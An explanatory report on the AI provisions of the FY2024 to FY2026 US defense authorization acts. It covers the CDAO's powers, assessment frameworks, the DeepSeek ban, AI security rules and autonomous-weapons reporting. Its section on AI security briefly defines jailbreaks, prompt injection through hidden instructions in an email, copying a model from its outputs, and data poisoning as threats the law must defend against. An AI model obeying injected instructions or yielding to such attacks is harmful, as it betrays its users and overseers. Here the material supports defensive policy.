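# AI provisions in US defense authorization acts, fiscal years 2024 to 2026

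## What a defense authorization act is, and what the three acts say about AI

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is a law that the US Congress passes each year to set defense policy and authorize spending by the Department of Defense, or Pentagon. The department has also used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025. Each act runs to hundreds of pages, and members of Congress use it to legislate on many subjects beyond the armed forces, now regularly including artificial intelligence (AI). According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), most of the federal AI legislation enacted since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has passed as part of the annual defense bill.

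The acts for fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 contain dozens of AI provisions. Some cover who oversees AI in the Pentagon, how officials must assess and secure AI systems, which foreign systems the military may not use, and what Congress must be told about autonomous weapons. Many others push the military to use more AI. A federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2026 had begun more than two months before its act became law in December 2025.

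### Authorization, appropriation and the "must-pass" label

Congress funds the military in two steps. An authorization act sets up or continues a program and names a sum that Congress may provide for it. An appropriations act then provides the money. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the first kind of act. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process, written by Congress's policy analysts, explains that the act gives no budget authority, which is the legal power to commit federal funds. It adds that the act has historically been a fairly reliable guide to what Congress later appropriates for particular programs.

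Congress can pass a defense authorization act without passing a regular defense appropriations act for the same year. The FY2025 act authorized $883.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA. The military then operated for the full fiscal year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely carries forward earlier funding. This had never happened before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Congress therefore passed no regular defense budget that took account of an order in the FY2025 act to start an AI pilot.

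In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) call the act one of the few "must-pass" bills in Congress. No law requires Congress to pass an NDAA, but it has done so for 65 fiscal years in a row, through FY2026. Because the bill is almost certain to become law, legislators attach measures that might stall on their own. The paper cites the Nunn-Lugar nonproliferation program, which began as a proposed amendment to the NDAA, and the FY2019 act, which effectively banned government use of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The FY2026 act likewise includes rules on American investment in foreign technology companies and gives local police new powers against drones.

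Congress has struggled to pass the FY2027 bill. The House passed it on July 22, 2026 by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The week before, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version from reaching the floor. A majority voted to take it up, 50 to 46, but that was not enough to proceed, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). A narrow first vote in the House doesn't reliably predict the outcome, though. The House passed its own FY2026 bill by 231 to 196, and three months later the compromise with the Senate received 312 votes.

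### From two bills to one law

The armed services committees of the House and the Senate each write a bill. Each chamber usually amends and passes its own version, and both must then agree on identical text. Traditionally, a conference committee, a temporary panel of members from both chambers, negotiates a compromise that each chamber can accept or reject but cannot amend.

A joint explanatory statement accompanies the compromise. In it, the negotiators explain which version of each disputed provision they adopted or why they dropped both, and sometimes ask the Pentagon for reports or briefings that the act does not mention. Congress does not enact the statement, so it does not have the force of law. Officials still read it because it records what the negotiators meant and because the same committees will write the next year's act.

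For FY2026, the leaders of the two committees negotiated the text without a formal conference. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the committees released their agreement on December 8, 2025, drafted as a House amendment to S. 1071, an unrelated Senate bill. The House approved it on December 10, the Senate approved it without changes on December 17, and President Trump signed it on December 18. The committees also published an explanatory statement, which has the same effect as one from a conference committee.

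The president signed the act ten days after its text was released, and by Kraus's count it has 1,259 pages. A member of Congress outside the negotiations had little chance to change any particular AI provision in that time. The important bargaining happened earlier and mostly in private, including the decision to leave out a measure that would have overridden state AI laws.

### Reading a provision by its legal force

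Two provisions on similar subjects can differ greatly in what they oblige anyone to do. The wording usually gives this away.

- "Shall", with a deadline, creates a duty. In section 1543 of the FY2024 act, for example, Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 270 days to establish a prize competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content. The text, in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), also has an end date: authority to run the competition expired on December 31, 2025.
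- "May" gives permission. An official who never uses it has broken no law.
- A prohibition forbids something outright, but often comes with waivers. The FY2026 ban on AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek is of this type, since the secretary can grant exceptions case by case for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.
- A reporting duty leaves the Pentagon free to act but obliges it to tell Congress. The FY2025 requirement for annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons works in this way.
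- A "sense of Congress" records an opinion and binds nobody. Section 5304 of the FY2026 act, on the responsible purchase and use of commercial spyware, is one example in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

A provision's wording can be weak even when its subject is important. Section 1638 of the FY2025 act covers AI and nuclear weapons, including the principle that humans decide whether to use those weapons. Its title presents it as a sense of Congress, and ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, describes it as a declaration of US policy. The same act also requires the Pentagon to develop distance-learning courses on AI, a more concrete task than anything in Section 1638.

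Even where the AI provisions use "shall", they generally attach no penalty to a missed deadline, so Congress has to follow up with letters, hearings and requests for briefings, as Basumallik and colleagues urge. Most of the required reports and briefings go to the congressional defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers). The public may never see this material, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the Pentagon has complied.

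Section 1542 of the FY2024 act concerns a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws, for "foundational" AI models that the Pentagon is bringing into its operations. The definition covers generative models that developers train on broad sets of unlabeled data and can adapt to different tasks with little extra training. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, clearly fit it.

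The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) had 180 days from enactment, until June 19, 2024, to develop the bounty program, "subject to the availability of appropriations". The CDAO "may carry out the program" but does not have to. Congress also specified that nothing in the subsection requires the Pentagon to implement the bounty in order to bring a model into use. The CDAO could therefore comply by developing a plan and never carrying it out, and would not need to develop even the plan if funds were unavailable.

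Section 1542 also imposes two firmer duties. The Secretary of Defense must ensure, where appropriate, that Pentagon contracts allow for participation in the bounty. Without such terms, a supplier's contract might rule out probing by outsiders. The CDAO also had to brief the congressional defense committees by December 22, 2024 on the development and implementation of relevant bug bounties and on long-term plans for them. The section does not otherwise require anyone to tell Congress whether a bounty ran.

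Summaries tend to lose such distinctions. AGORA, ETO's public tracker of AI laws and policies, describes the subtitle as directing the Secretary of Defense to "implement" a bug bounty program. The statutory text below that summary gives the job to the CDAO and makes implementation voluntary.

### The three acts side by side

No single count of AI provisions covers all three acts. For FY2025, ETO lists 22 sections, plus an AI subtitle that would add several more if its sections were counted individually. The list is broad, including sections on underwater drones and mobile phone protection, but it leaves out budget lines for AI programs. For FY2026, Basumallik and his co-authors count "nearly two dozen" provisions. The FY2024 figure below counts only the five sections in that act's AI subtitle, not AI provisions elsewhere in the act, so it is not evidence that Congress did less that year.

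| Act | Public law | Signed | Final votes | AI provisions | Main emphasis on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | 118-31 | December 22, 2023 | Senate 87-13, House 310-118 | 5 in the AI subtitle alone | Department-wide plans and guidance, generative AI, a study of vulnerabilities |
| FY2025 | 118-159 | December 23, 2024 | House 281-140, Senate 85-14 | 22 sections plus an AI subtitle | Pilots, training, computing, reports on autonomous weapons |
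| FY2026 | 119-60 | December 18, 2025 | House 312-112, Senate 77-20 | Nearly two dozen | Assessment, security, bans on foreign AI, planning for more advanced systems |

In the FY2024 act, Congress mostly asked the Pentagon to write strategies, define terms and study weaknesses. By the FY2026 act, it was asking for standing bodies and common standards, and had begun to exclude particular suppliers. All three acts include measures to spread the use of AI.

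### Provisions that promote the use of AI

The FY2025 act relies heavily on pilot programs, which let Congress order a trial without committing the Pentagon to a permanent program. Section 237 requires the Secretary of Defense to start one that uses AI-enabled software to improve specified workflows and operations tasks. Section 236 requires the Pentagon to conduct another, through public-private partnerships, on AI for biotechnology with national security uses.

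In section 235 of the FY2025 act, Congress told the CDAO to create a venue and testing processes by June 1, 2025, for comparing automated target recognition algorithms, which pick out possible targets in sensor data. Congress also required tests by September 1 of algorithms from Replicator, the Pentagon's effort to field large numbers of inexpensive drones. The act expands online training in digital subjects to help staff work with new software.

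Many of the FY2026 measures concern routine operations. Section 350 requires the Army, Navy and Air Force each to set up pilots that use AI to improve the maintenance of ground vehicles. This builds on section 233 of the FY2025 act, which required policies for using the Pentagon's operational data, with AI, in maintenance. Section 347 extends the use of AI in logistics, and other sections do the same for supply-chain monitoring and financial audits. Section 225 directs the Army to expand robotic automation at certain munitions plants. Maintenance and auditing are sensible places to begin because they produce a great deal of data, and a mistake there is usually easier to catch and correct than one on a battlefield.

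The FY2026 act also covers research. LegisLetter's *S. 1071*, a guide to the bill text, describes section 224 as establishing a National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute. Summaries can use verbs like "establishes" for either a duty or a permission, as with the bug bounty, so the word alone doesn't show whether the Pentagon must create the institute.

Section 1534 of the FY2026 act, on AI "sandboxes", is the most developed of the adoption measures. A sandbox is a secure, isolated computing environment where people can try AI tools without affecting the systems the military depends on. The CDAO had to set up a task force on sandboxes by April 1, 2026 and brief the congressional defense committees on its goals by August 1. The task force is to write standard requirements for sandboxes across the Pentagon and will close on January 1, 2030.

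Developers commonly use sandboxes to build and test software. In this section, Congress gave at least as much attention to ordinary staff, specifying in the definition that users should need no specialized technical knowledge. Basumallik and colleagues praise that choice because employees of an organization with such high stakes need somewhere to make mistakes safely while they learn. They add that the section does not directly address how a successful experiment should move from the sandbox into daily use, and that the Pentagon's heavy procedures could keep good tools from making that move.

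It is hard to judge how much difference these provisions make, because the Pentagon's leaders also want the military to adopt AI. In December 2025, the month the FY2026 act became law, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the military generative AI from companies including Google and xAI. He later released a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. Kraus notes that Congress and the executive branch share this focus on adoption. The Pentagon would probably have started some of the pilots and sandboxes without a statute, but a legal deadline gives Congress grounds to ask about the less fashionable ones, such as truck maintenance.

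Committee drafts of the FY2027 act continue in the same direction, with provisions on using AI agents at scale and on competition in AI procurement. Congress had not finished the bill by early December 2026. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first procedural step toward passing it together with stopgap funding, ahead of a December 11 shutdown deadline. By December 7 senators were close to releasing the text, according to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026), but House Republican leaders preferred to fund the government first and perhaps take up the defense bill the following week.

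## Who oversees AI in the Pentagon, and how systems are to be assessed

Congress has given many of the AI duties in the three acts to one official, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office is also called the CDAO. The smaller duties include planning the bug bounty and leading the sandbox task force. The officer also has to decide how the Pentagon assesses whether an AI system is fit to use, while leading the effort to expand its use of AI.

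### The CDAO's powers and place in the hierarchy

The Pentagon created its first central AI body, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in 2018 and placed it under the department's chief information officer. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the department to create the CDAO, which would succeed the center and report directly to her office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The new office absorbed the center and three other organizations that handled data and digital services.

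The CDAO was supposed to have a charter by June 1, 2022, but two years later it was still a draft, according to a November 2024 evaluation by the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. Officials told the inspectors that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's responsibilities. The Pentagon has since issued the charter. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites the charter as giving the CDAO the main responsibility for overseeing AI policy.

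Congress strengthened the office in the FY2024 act. *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521* lets the CDAO access and control, on the secretary's behalf, any data that a part of the Pentagon collects or uses. AI developers need good data, and without this power each armed service could withhold its own. The CDAO's separate authority to buy technology would have expired in October 2025, but section 1541 extended it to October 2029. Congress also gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 30 days to send it a plan for using this authority, and the CDAO 90 days to demonstrate a working capability bought with it.

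Craig Martell was the first CDAO, and Radha Plumb took over in April 2024, according to GovCIO's *The CAIOs Leading Responsible AI Development Across Government*. The current head, Cameron Stanley, previously worked on national security at Amazon Web Services.

The office also stopped reporting directly to the Pentagon's top leadership on August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's technology chief. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters said it would bring research and deployment together. A defense official told MeriTalk that it would add no layers of review, and Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting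 deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move much more quickly.

Shanahan's prediction looks wrong in one respect, since Hegseth has made AI one of his most visible causes. But even with plenty of money and attention for spreading AI, the CDAO can still be too junior to make a four-star command stop using a faulty system. If Congress wants to restore the old arrangement, it can use the FY2024 act as a model. That act required the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, to report directly to the secretary.

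The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered agencies in September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that his order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one. The change does not alter existing AI rules, so the office keeps the duties Congress gave the CDAO.

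The new website may matter more than the new name because it lists only Stanley and Mapes, while earlier versions also named other officials (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who now runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting.

### The Governing Council

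Section 1521 also created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council to oversee AI policy across the department. The CDAO heads it. Its members include the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and policy, the chief information officer, the head of cost analysis and the top buying official of each military department. These officials control budgets, purchases and networks, so an agreement among them would carry weight. Since the 2025 move, the CDAO has reported to one of the council's members, the under secretary for research.

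The council must meet at least twice each fiscal year. Its duties include issuing guidance on the ethical use of AI and on reducing unintended bias in algorithms, and recommending how the military should use AI in operations. It also reviews AI spending for compliance with Pentagon policy, but only to the extent that its head, the CDAO, "considers necessary".

Congress required a first report on the council's activities by June 19, 2024 and another at least every 18 months after that. If the first arrived on time, the second was due by December 2025. The reports go to the secretary and the congressional defense committees, and the section does not require their publication. The inspector general's 2024 evaluation mentions a "CDAO Council" that handled data governance and disputes over AI adoption. This may be the same body under a shorter name, but the mention is weak evidence that the statutory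 council was carrying out its duties.

The council's original duties mostly concern the Pentagon's own use of AI. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225* also requires it to identify AI models and advanced AI technologies that could threaten national security if an adversary gained access to them. The council must then develop strategies to keep "potent" models from adversary countries, and recommend laws or other measures to Congress and federal agencies.

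The wording is broad enough to cover a model that a private company built and never sold to the military, and the section does not define "potent". But the council cannot order the company to do anything. If the council concluded that a thief could use a model to design cyberattacks, it could plan against the theft and ask Congress or another agency to act.

### Test, fix or stop: section 1544(b)

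"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for building and using AI in line with five ethical principles that it adopted in February 2020. Under these, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In section 1544(b) of the FY2024 act, Congress tried to give the principles some force by ordering the secretary, acting through the CDAO, to set up a process with these steps:

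1. The CDAO selects a framework for testing and evaluation that puts the principles into practice, with clear criteria for passing. In setting the criteria, the Pentagon must consider weaknesses that AI in the hands of China, Russia or another adversary could exploit.
2. Officials assess whether a given AI technology that the Pentagon uses complies with the framework.
3. If it does not, they report the failure and try to fix it.
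4. If they cannot fix it, the Pentagon stops using the technology until an effective fix is achievable.

If an image-recognition tool found vehicles reliably in desert footage but not in snow, officials who discovered this would have to report it, try to correct it (perhaps by retraining the tool), and withdraw the tool if nothing worked. But the section sets no deadline for the correction, does not require officials to suspend the tool in the meantime, and does not specify who must receive the report. It also requires a process for assessing "a given" technology but sets no date by which officials must have assessed each one.

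Congress allowed 120 days, until April 20, 2024, for this process and for 14 other tasks in the same section, such as a strategic plan for generative AI and guidance on the human role when AI proposes lethal actions. It asked for a briefing by May 20. That was very little time to write criteria for everything from maintenance software to target recognition.

Public evidence of compliance is indirect. There is a reasonable sign of progress on one of the 14 tasks, a procedure for reviewing the Pentagon's AI strategy. In following up an older audit, GAO credited the CDAO with March 2024 guidance that provides for a yearly review. The inspector general found that the plan for implementing the strategy was still a draft in June 2024, but the Pentagon had approved it by November.

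The evidence on section 1544(b) itself is weaker. The CDAO developed a Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps project teams compare their work with the ethical principles. The inspector general's evaluation quotes the CDAO describing this process as "voluntary". A program manager who can decline the assessment can also avoid the duty to fix or stop, so the toolkit alone would not satisfy the statute.

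GAO then asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use case each between June and August 2025, when the statutory process should have been running for more than a year. Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had started to. GAO warned against generalizing from ten cases when the Pentagon had reported 378, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. Still, the answers suggest that the test had not yet reached every part of the department.

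The Pentagon also had few people to run such a test. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the CDAO's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office restructured after its move under research and engineering. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete.

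The Responsible AI Working Council, a working-level body separate from the Governing Council, has existed since 2021 to coordinate the Pentagon's Responsible AI work. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes GAO's findings at length, also reports that the Marine Corps had no Responsible AI tools on its classified systems and that the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the working council a charter and address a staff shortage.

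### A second attempt: section 1533

Two years after ordering the process in section 1544(b), Congress again ordered a common assessment framework. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) assigns the work to a cross-functional team, drawn from offices that normally work separately. The CDAO heads this team too. Its members include chief AI and information officers from the military departments, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, along with senior acquisition officials.

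The secretary had to establish the team by June 1, 2026 and must name lead organizations for particular uses of AI by January 1, 2027. The framework, due by June 1, 2027, must cover performance standards, documentation, testing procedures, security, compliance with ethical principles, and how often officials should revalidate a model. The secretary must assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028. The team closes at the end of 2030, after handing its work to a successor.

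Congress also wanted a briefing within 30 days of the completion of each of these steps. This is a flaw in the drafting, because the Pentagon owes no briefing on a step it never completes. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to a House subcommittee less than three weeks before the June deadline, does not mention the team, and section 1533 does not require the Pentagon to announce it publicly.

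A system must meet three tests to count as major:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 Pentagon users use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's own functions, such as personnel management.

For example, a chatbot with 600 users might help staff search and update personnel records. If a breach of the records system would seriously harm the people whose records it holds, the chatbot meets all three tests and the Pentagon must assess it by January 2028. The Pentagon might not have to assess the same chatbot if staff used it only to tidy up meeting notes and it had no connection to a sensitive system.

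A far more powerful model that 40 researchers use to find weaknesses in enemy networks would fall outside the duty, both because it has too few users and because Congress excluded systems used solely for research. If a command gave it to 40 planners for real operations instead, it would still have too few users. Basumallik and colleagues worry about this gap because some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. They suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess such systems, and perhaps require standards in a later act.

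The number of users is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is, though it is convenient to measure. Section 1544(b) has no user threshold. It covers AI technology that the Pentagon uses, however few people use it, and section 1533 does not repeal it. The older provision also requires officials to stop using a system they cannot fix. Section 1533 has no such requirement. It sets a date for the assessments but does not specify what follows a bad result. The Pentagon would come closest to what Congress seems to have wanted by assessing systems under the new framework and applying the older rule to those that do badly.

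### Planning for more advanced AI

A separate committee is supposed to look further ahead. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A close version of the proposal became law that December as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

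The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, which makes it more senior than any body the CDAO heads. Its members also include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, several under secretaries and the CDAO. The committee has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study what adversaries are doing and propose defenses.

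The committee must also develop a strategy with guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place "to the extent practical", and consider how people could override an AI system. The act does not define AGI, but this matters less than it might because the policy must cover anything beyond the existing frontier. The harder problem is that the frontier moves, so a system that was more advanced than any other when Congress wrote the section could be in ordinary use by the time the committee reports.

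That report is due on January 31, 2027. It must be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, which is unusual for reports in these acts. The committee has to meet at least once every three months, and the section expires on December 31, 2027. If the committee had started on its deadline of April 1, 2026, it would have had time for perhaps four regular meetings before reporting. Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues expect that busy principals may be tempted to pass the work to subordinates, who could write an adequate report but leave the difficult disagreements for later.

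In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. In the letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he suggested that the committee study whether AI could speed up AI research so much that one country gained a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect secret Chinese data centers.

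As of June 30, 2026, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee or whether it had met. No public report of a meeting seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon does not have to announce either step, so the committee may be working without public notice. The January report will give the public its first firm way to check.

### The case for speed, and doubts about the statute

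Weeks after the FY2026 act became law, Hegseth issued an "AI-first" strategy with a different emphasis. The six-page document, dated January 9, 2026, centers on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", according to Breaking Defense. It calls for officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove obstacles to adoption. As GAO describes it, the strategy redefines Responsible AI to require models free of suppliers' usage rules that might limit lawful military applications.

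Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, made the fullest case to Congress for this approach. Older programs, he wrote, kept troops away from developers and often delivered tools that were already obsolete. The Maven team instead put engineers beside the analysts who would use the software. He credited Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the war with Iran, and with cutting the time to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. He also pointed to China's heavy investment in computing and energy. On this view, slow approval leads to deaths and lost battles that a safety review does not account for.

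That is a serious argument, and the speed gains are probably real. But Stanley gave figures only for pace and volume, not for wrongly identified targets or how often commanders rejected Maven's output, so his statement is not enough to judge the drawbacks of that speed. With more than 50,000 users and a central role in targeting, Maven would almost certainly count as a major AI system under section 1533. The deadline for assessing it falls nearly two years after the operation began.

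The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI treats testing as a way to speed adoption, on the grounds that troops use tools they trust. Congress likewise told the Section 1533 team to enable "rapid development or procurement" as well as evaluation.

Kraus thinks the framework may put less emphasis on safety than its statutory text suggests. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no minimum performance level and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. Hegseth's strategy cannot cancel a statute, so the Pentagon still has to produce a framework and carry out the assessments. But it could comply with the law while setting undemanding standards for both. Hegseth has also ordered the official leading that work to align existing AI policy with the strategy.

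On June 5, 2026, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to update their procurement processes so that they could rapidly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how the Pentagon would coordinate these updates with the purchasing guidelines that section 1533 requires.

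On August 31, officials announced that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Vincent called the addition long-anticipated, so the memorandum may have had little to do with it. GenAI.mil already had more than 1.2 million users by May, and the common framework for assessing its models was not due until nine months after the August announcement.

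## Security rules, bans on foreign AI, and reports on autonomous weapons

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to put a cybersecurity policy for AI into effect across the department within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. This deadline is much earlier than the one for assessing the Pentagon's major AI systems, which is in 2028. Other sections exclude one Chinese developer's AI and require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it approves an autonomous weapon or lets one skip review.

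### Protecting AI from tampering and theft

The policy under section 1512 must address threats specific to AI. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. Attackers can also copy a model by studying large numbers of its answers, or hide malicious code in the file that stores it. The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring, and training requirements for staff.

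Section 1513 names data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The Congressional Research Service and the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* instead list it among the threats in section 1512. The difference matters little in practice because section 1512 covers supply chain attacks and the corruption of AI systems in general.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is broader because it applies to private companies. It requires the secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards covering insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft. He must then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Pentagon's addition to federal purchasing rules, or take "other similar action" to make contractors follow the standards.

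The rules would apply to anyone whose agreement with the Pentagon involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting AI that the department has acquired. If one company sold the Pentagon a language model and another ran it in a data center, both would be covered. The rules would protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it), source code and training data. Congress wants requirements tailored to each task, so the hosting company might have to control who can enter the building and copy the weights, while the developer might have to check its training data for tampering. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks the government uses for work such as intelligence and military command.

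Protection at that level could be expensive and slow to install. When the secretary writes the contract rules, he must weigh how much they would slow AI development against how much they would reduce security risks. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favor speed, given Hegseth's January 2026 strategy. But Congress separately told the secretary to "ensure" that the framework contains the strict top level, so he would probably struggle to justify dropping it altogether. He could more easily delay it, because Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework or changing the contract rules.

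Congress required the Pentagon to send the congressional defense committees a status update on section 1513 by June 16, 2026, and to send the two armed services committees a report by August 31 on how well its AI security practices work. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish these documents, and there seems to be no public confirmation that it met either deadline. Writing in July, Basumallik and colleagues urged Congress to be persistent in reviewing the June update but did not say whether Congress had received it.

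The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has a role well beyond Pentagon contractors. Section 6504 of the FY2025 act wrote the NSA's AI Security Center into law. Section 6601 of the FY2026 act requires guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, for the NSA to share with companies, researchers and other agencies. A company that sells nothing to the government does not have to follow this guidance.

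Congress also wrote rules for the intelligence agencies' own AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) requires agency heads to track how well their systems perform, including whether they are safe, fair and lawful. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* warns that a model that misreads a foreign language could lead an agency to treat an innocent person as a threat. WilmerHale points out that section 6602 gives agencies little guidance on how to evaluate their systems and prohibits no uses of AI. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses such as machine translation and object recognition.

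### Which foreign AI the Pentagon may not use

Section 1532 of the FY2026 act bans AI from DeepSeek and its funder, High Flyer. According to Kraus, the ban also covers companies linked to High Flyer, and the section includes an instruction to consider extending the ban. The text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* supports this account. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader ban that also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and WilmerHale gives a similar account.

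The confusion probably comes from two similar terms. "Covered artificial intelligence" means AI developed by DeepSeek, by High Flyer, or by an entity that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or has at least a 20 percent stake in. The secretary had to require its removal from Pentagon systems and devices by January 17, 2026. A "covered artificial intelligence company" can be any AI supplier that is based in one of the four countries, is under the unmitigated control or influence of one of them, or is on certain US government lists. For these companies, the secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance to exclude AI that he determined was a national security risk.

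A Pentagon office that used a chatbot from another Chinese company would therefore violate section 1532 only if the secretary had issued such guidance, although other security rules might prohibit the use. The secretary had to consider the matter by January 17, more than seven months before the Pentagon's report on AI security was due. Having the report first would have been useful, because it must assess the risks of models from foreign countries of concern.

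Contractors may not use DeepSeek's or High Flyer's AI in performing a Pentagon contract, but the section does not bar them from using it in unrelated work. If the secretary excludes another company's AI, the contractor ban also covers that AI. *AI supply chain and security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, compares these measures to the FY2019 restrictions on Huawei equipment.

The ban depends on who developed a model, regardless of where it runs, so a contractor can't get around it by downloading a DeepSeek model and running it on American servers. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that an American company builds on top of DeepSeek's, because Congress extended the ban to "successor" AI without defining the word.

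The secretary can waive the ban for research, national security testing and analysis, counterterrorism, other military operations, or "mission critical functions". The research and testing exceptions make sense because analysts need to study Chinese models. The last exception could cover almost anything a commander considers important. The secretary must take the steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risks of a waiver, but section 1532 does not require him to tell Congress about it.

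*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604* gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until February 16, 2026, to write standards requiring the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from national security systems. The standards also apply to systems that contractors run for the agencies, with exceptions for research and national security. This ban covers only the DeepSeek "application" and its successors, so it is narrower than the Pentagon's ban in section 1532, which covers any AI that the company developed.

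### Directive 3000.09 and what Congress must be told

Congress has been more cautious about autonomous weapons. None of the three acts forbids any, and neither does the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as certain guided missiles, engage only targets that an operator has selected.

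The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require a person to control the weapon manually or approve each shot. A commander might study an area, decide the weapon can operate there lawfully, and leave it to find its own targets.

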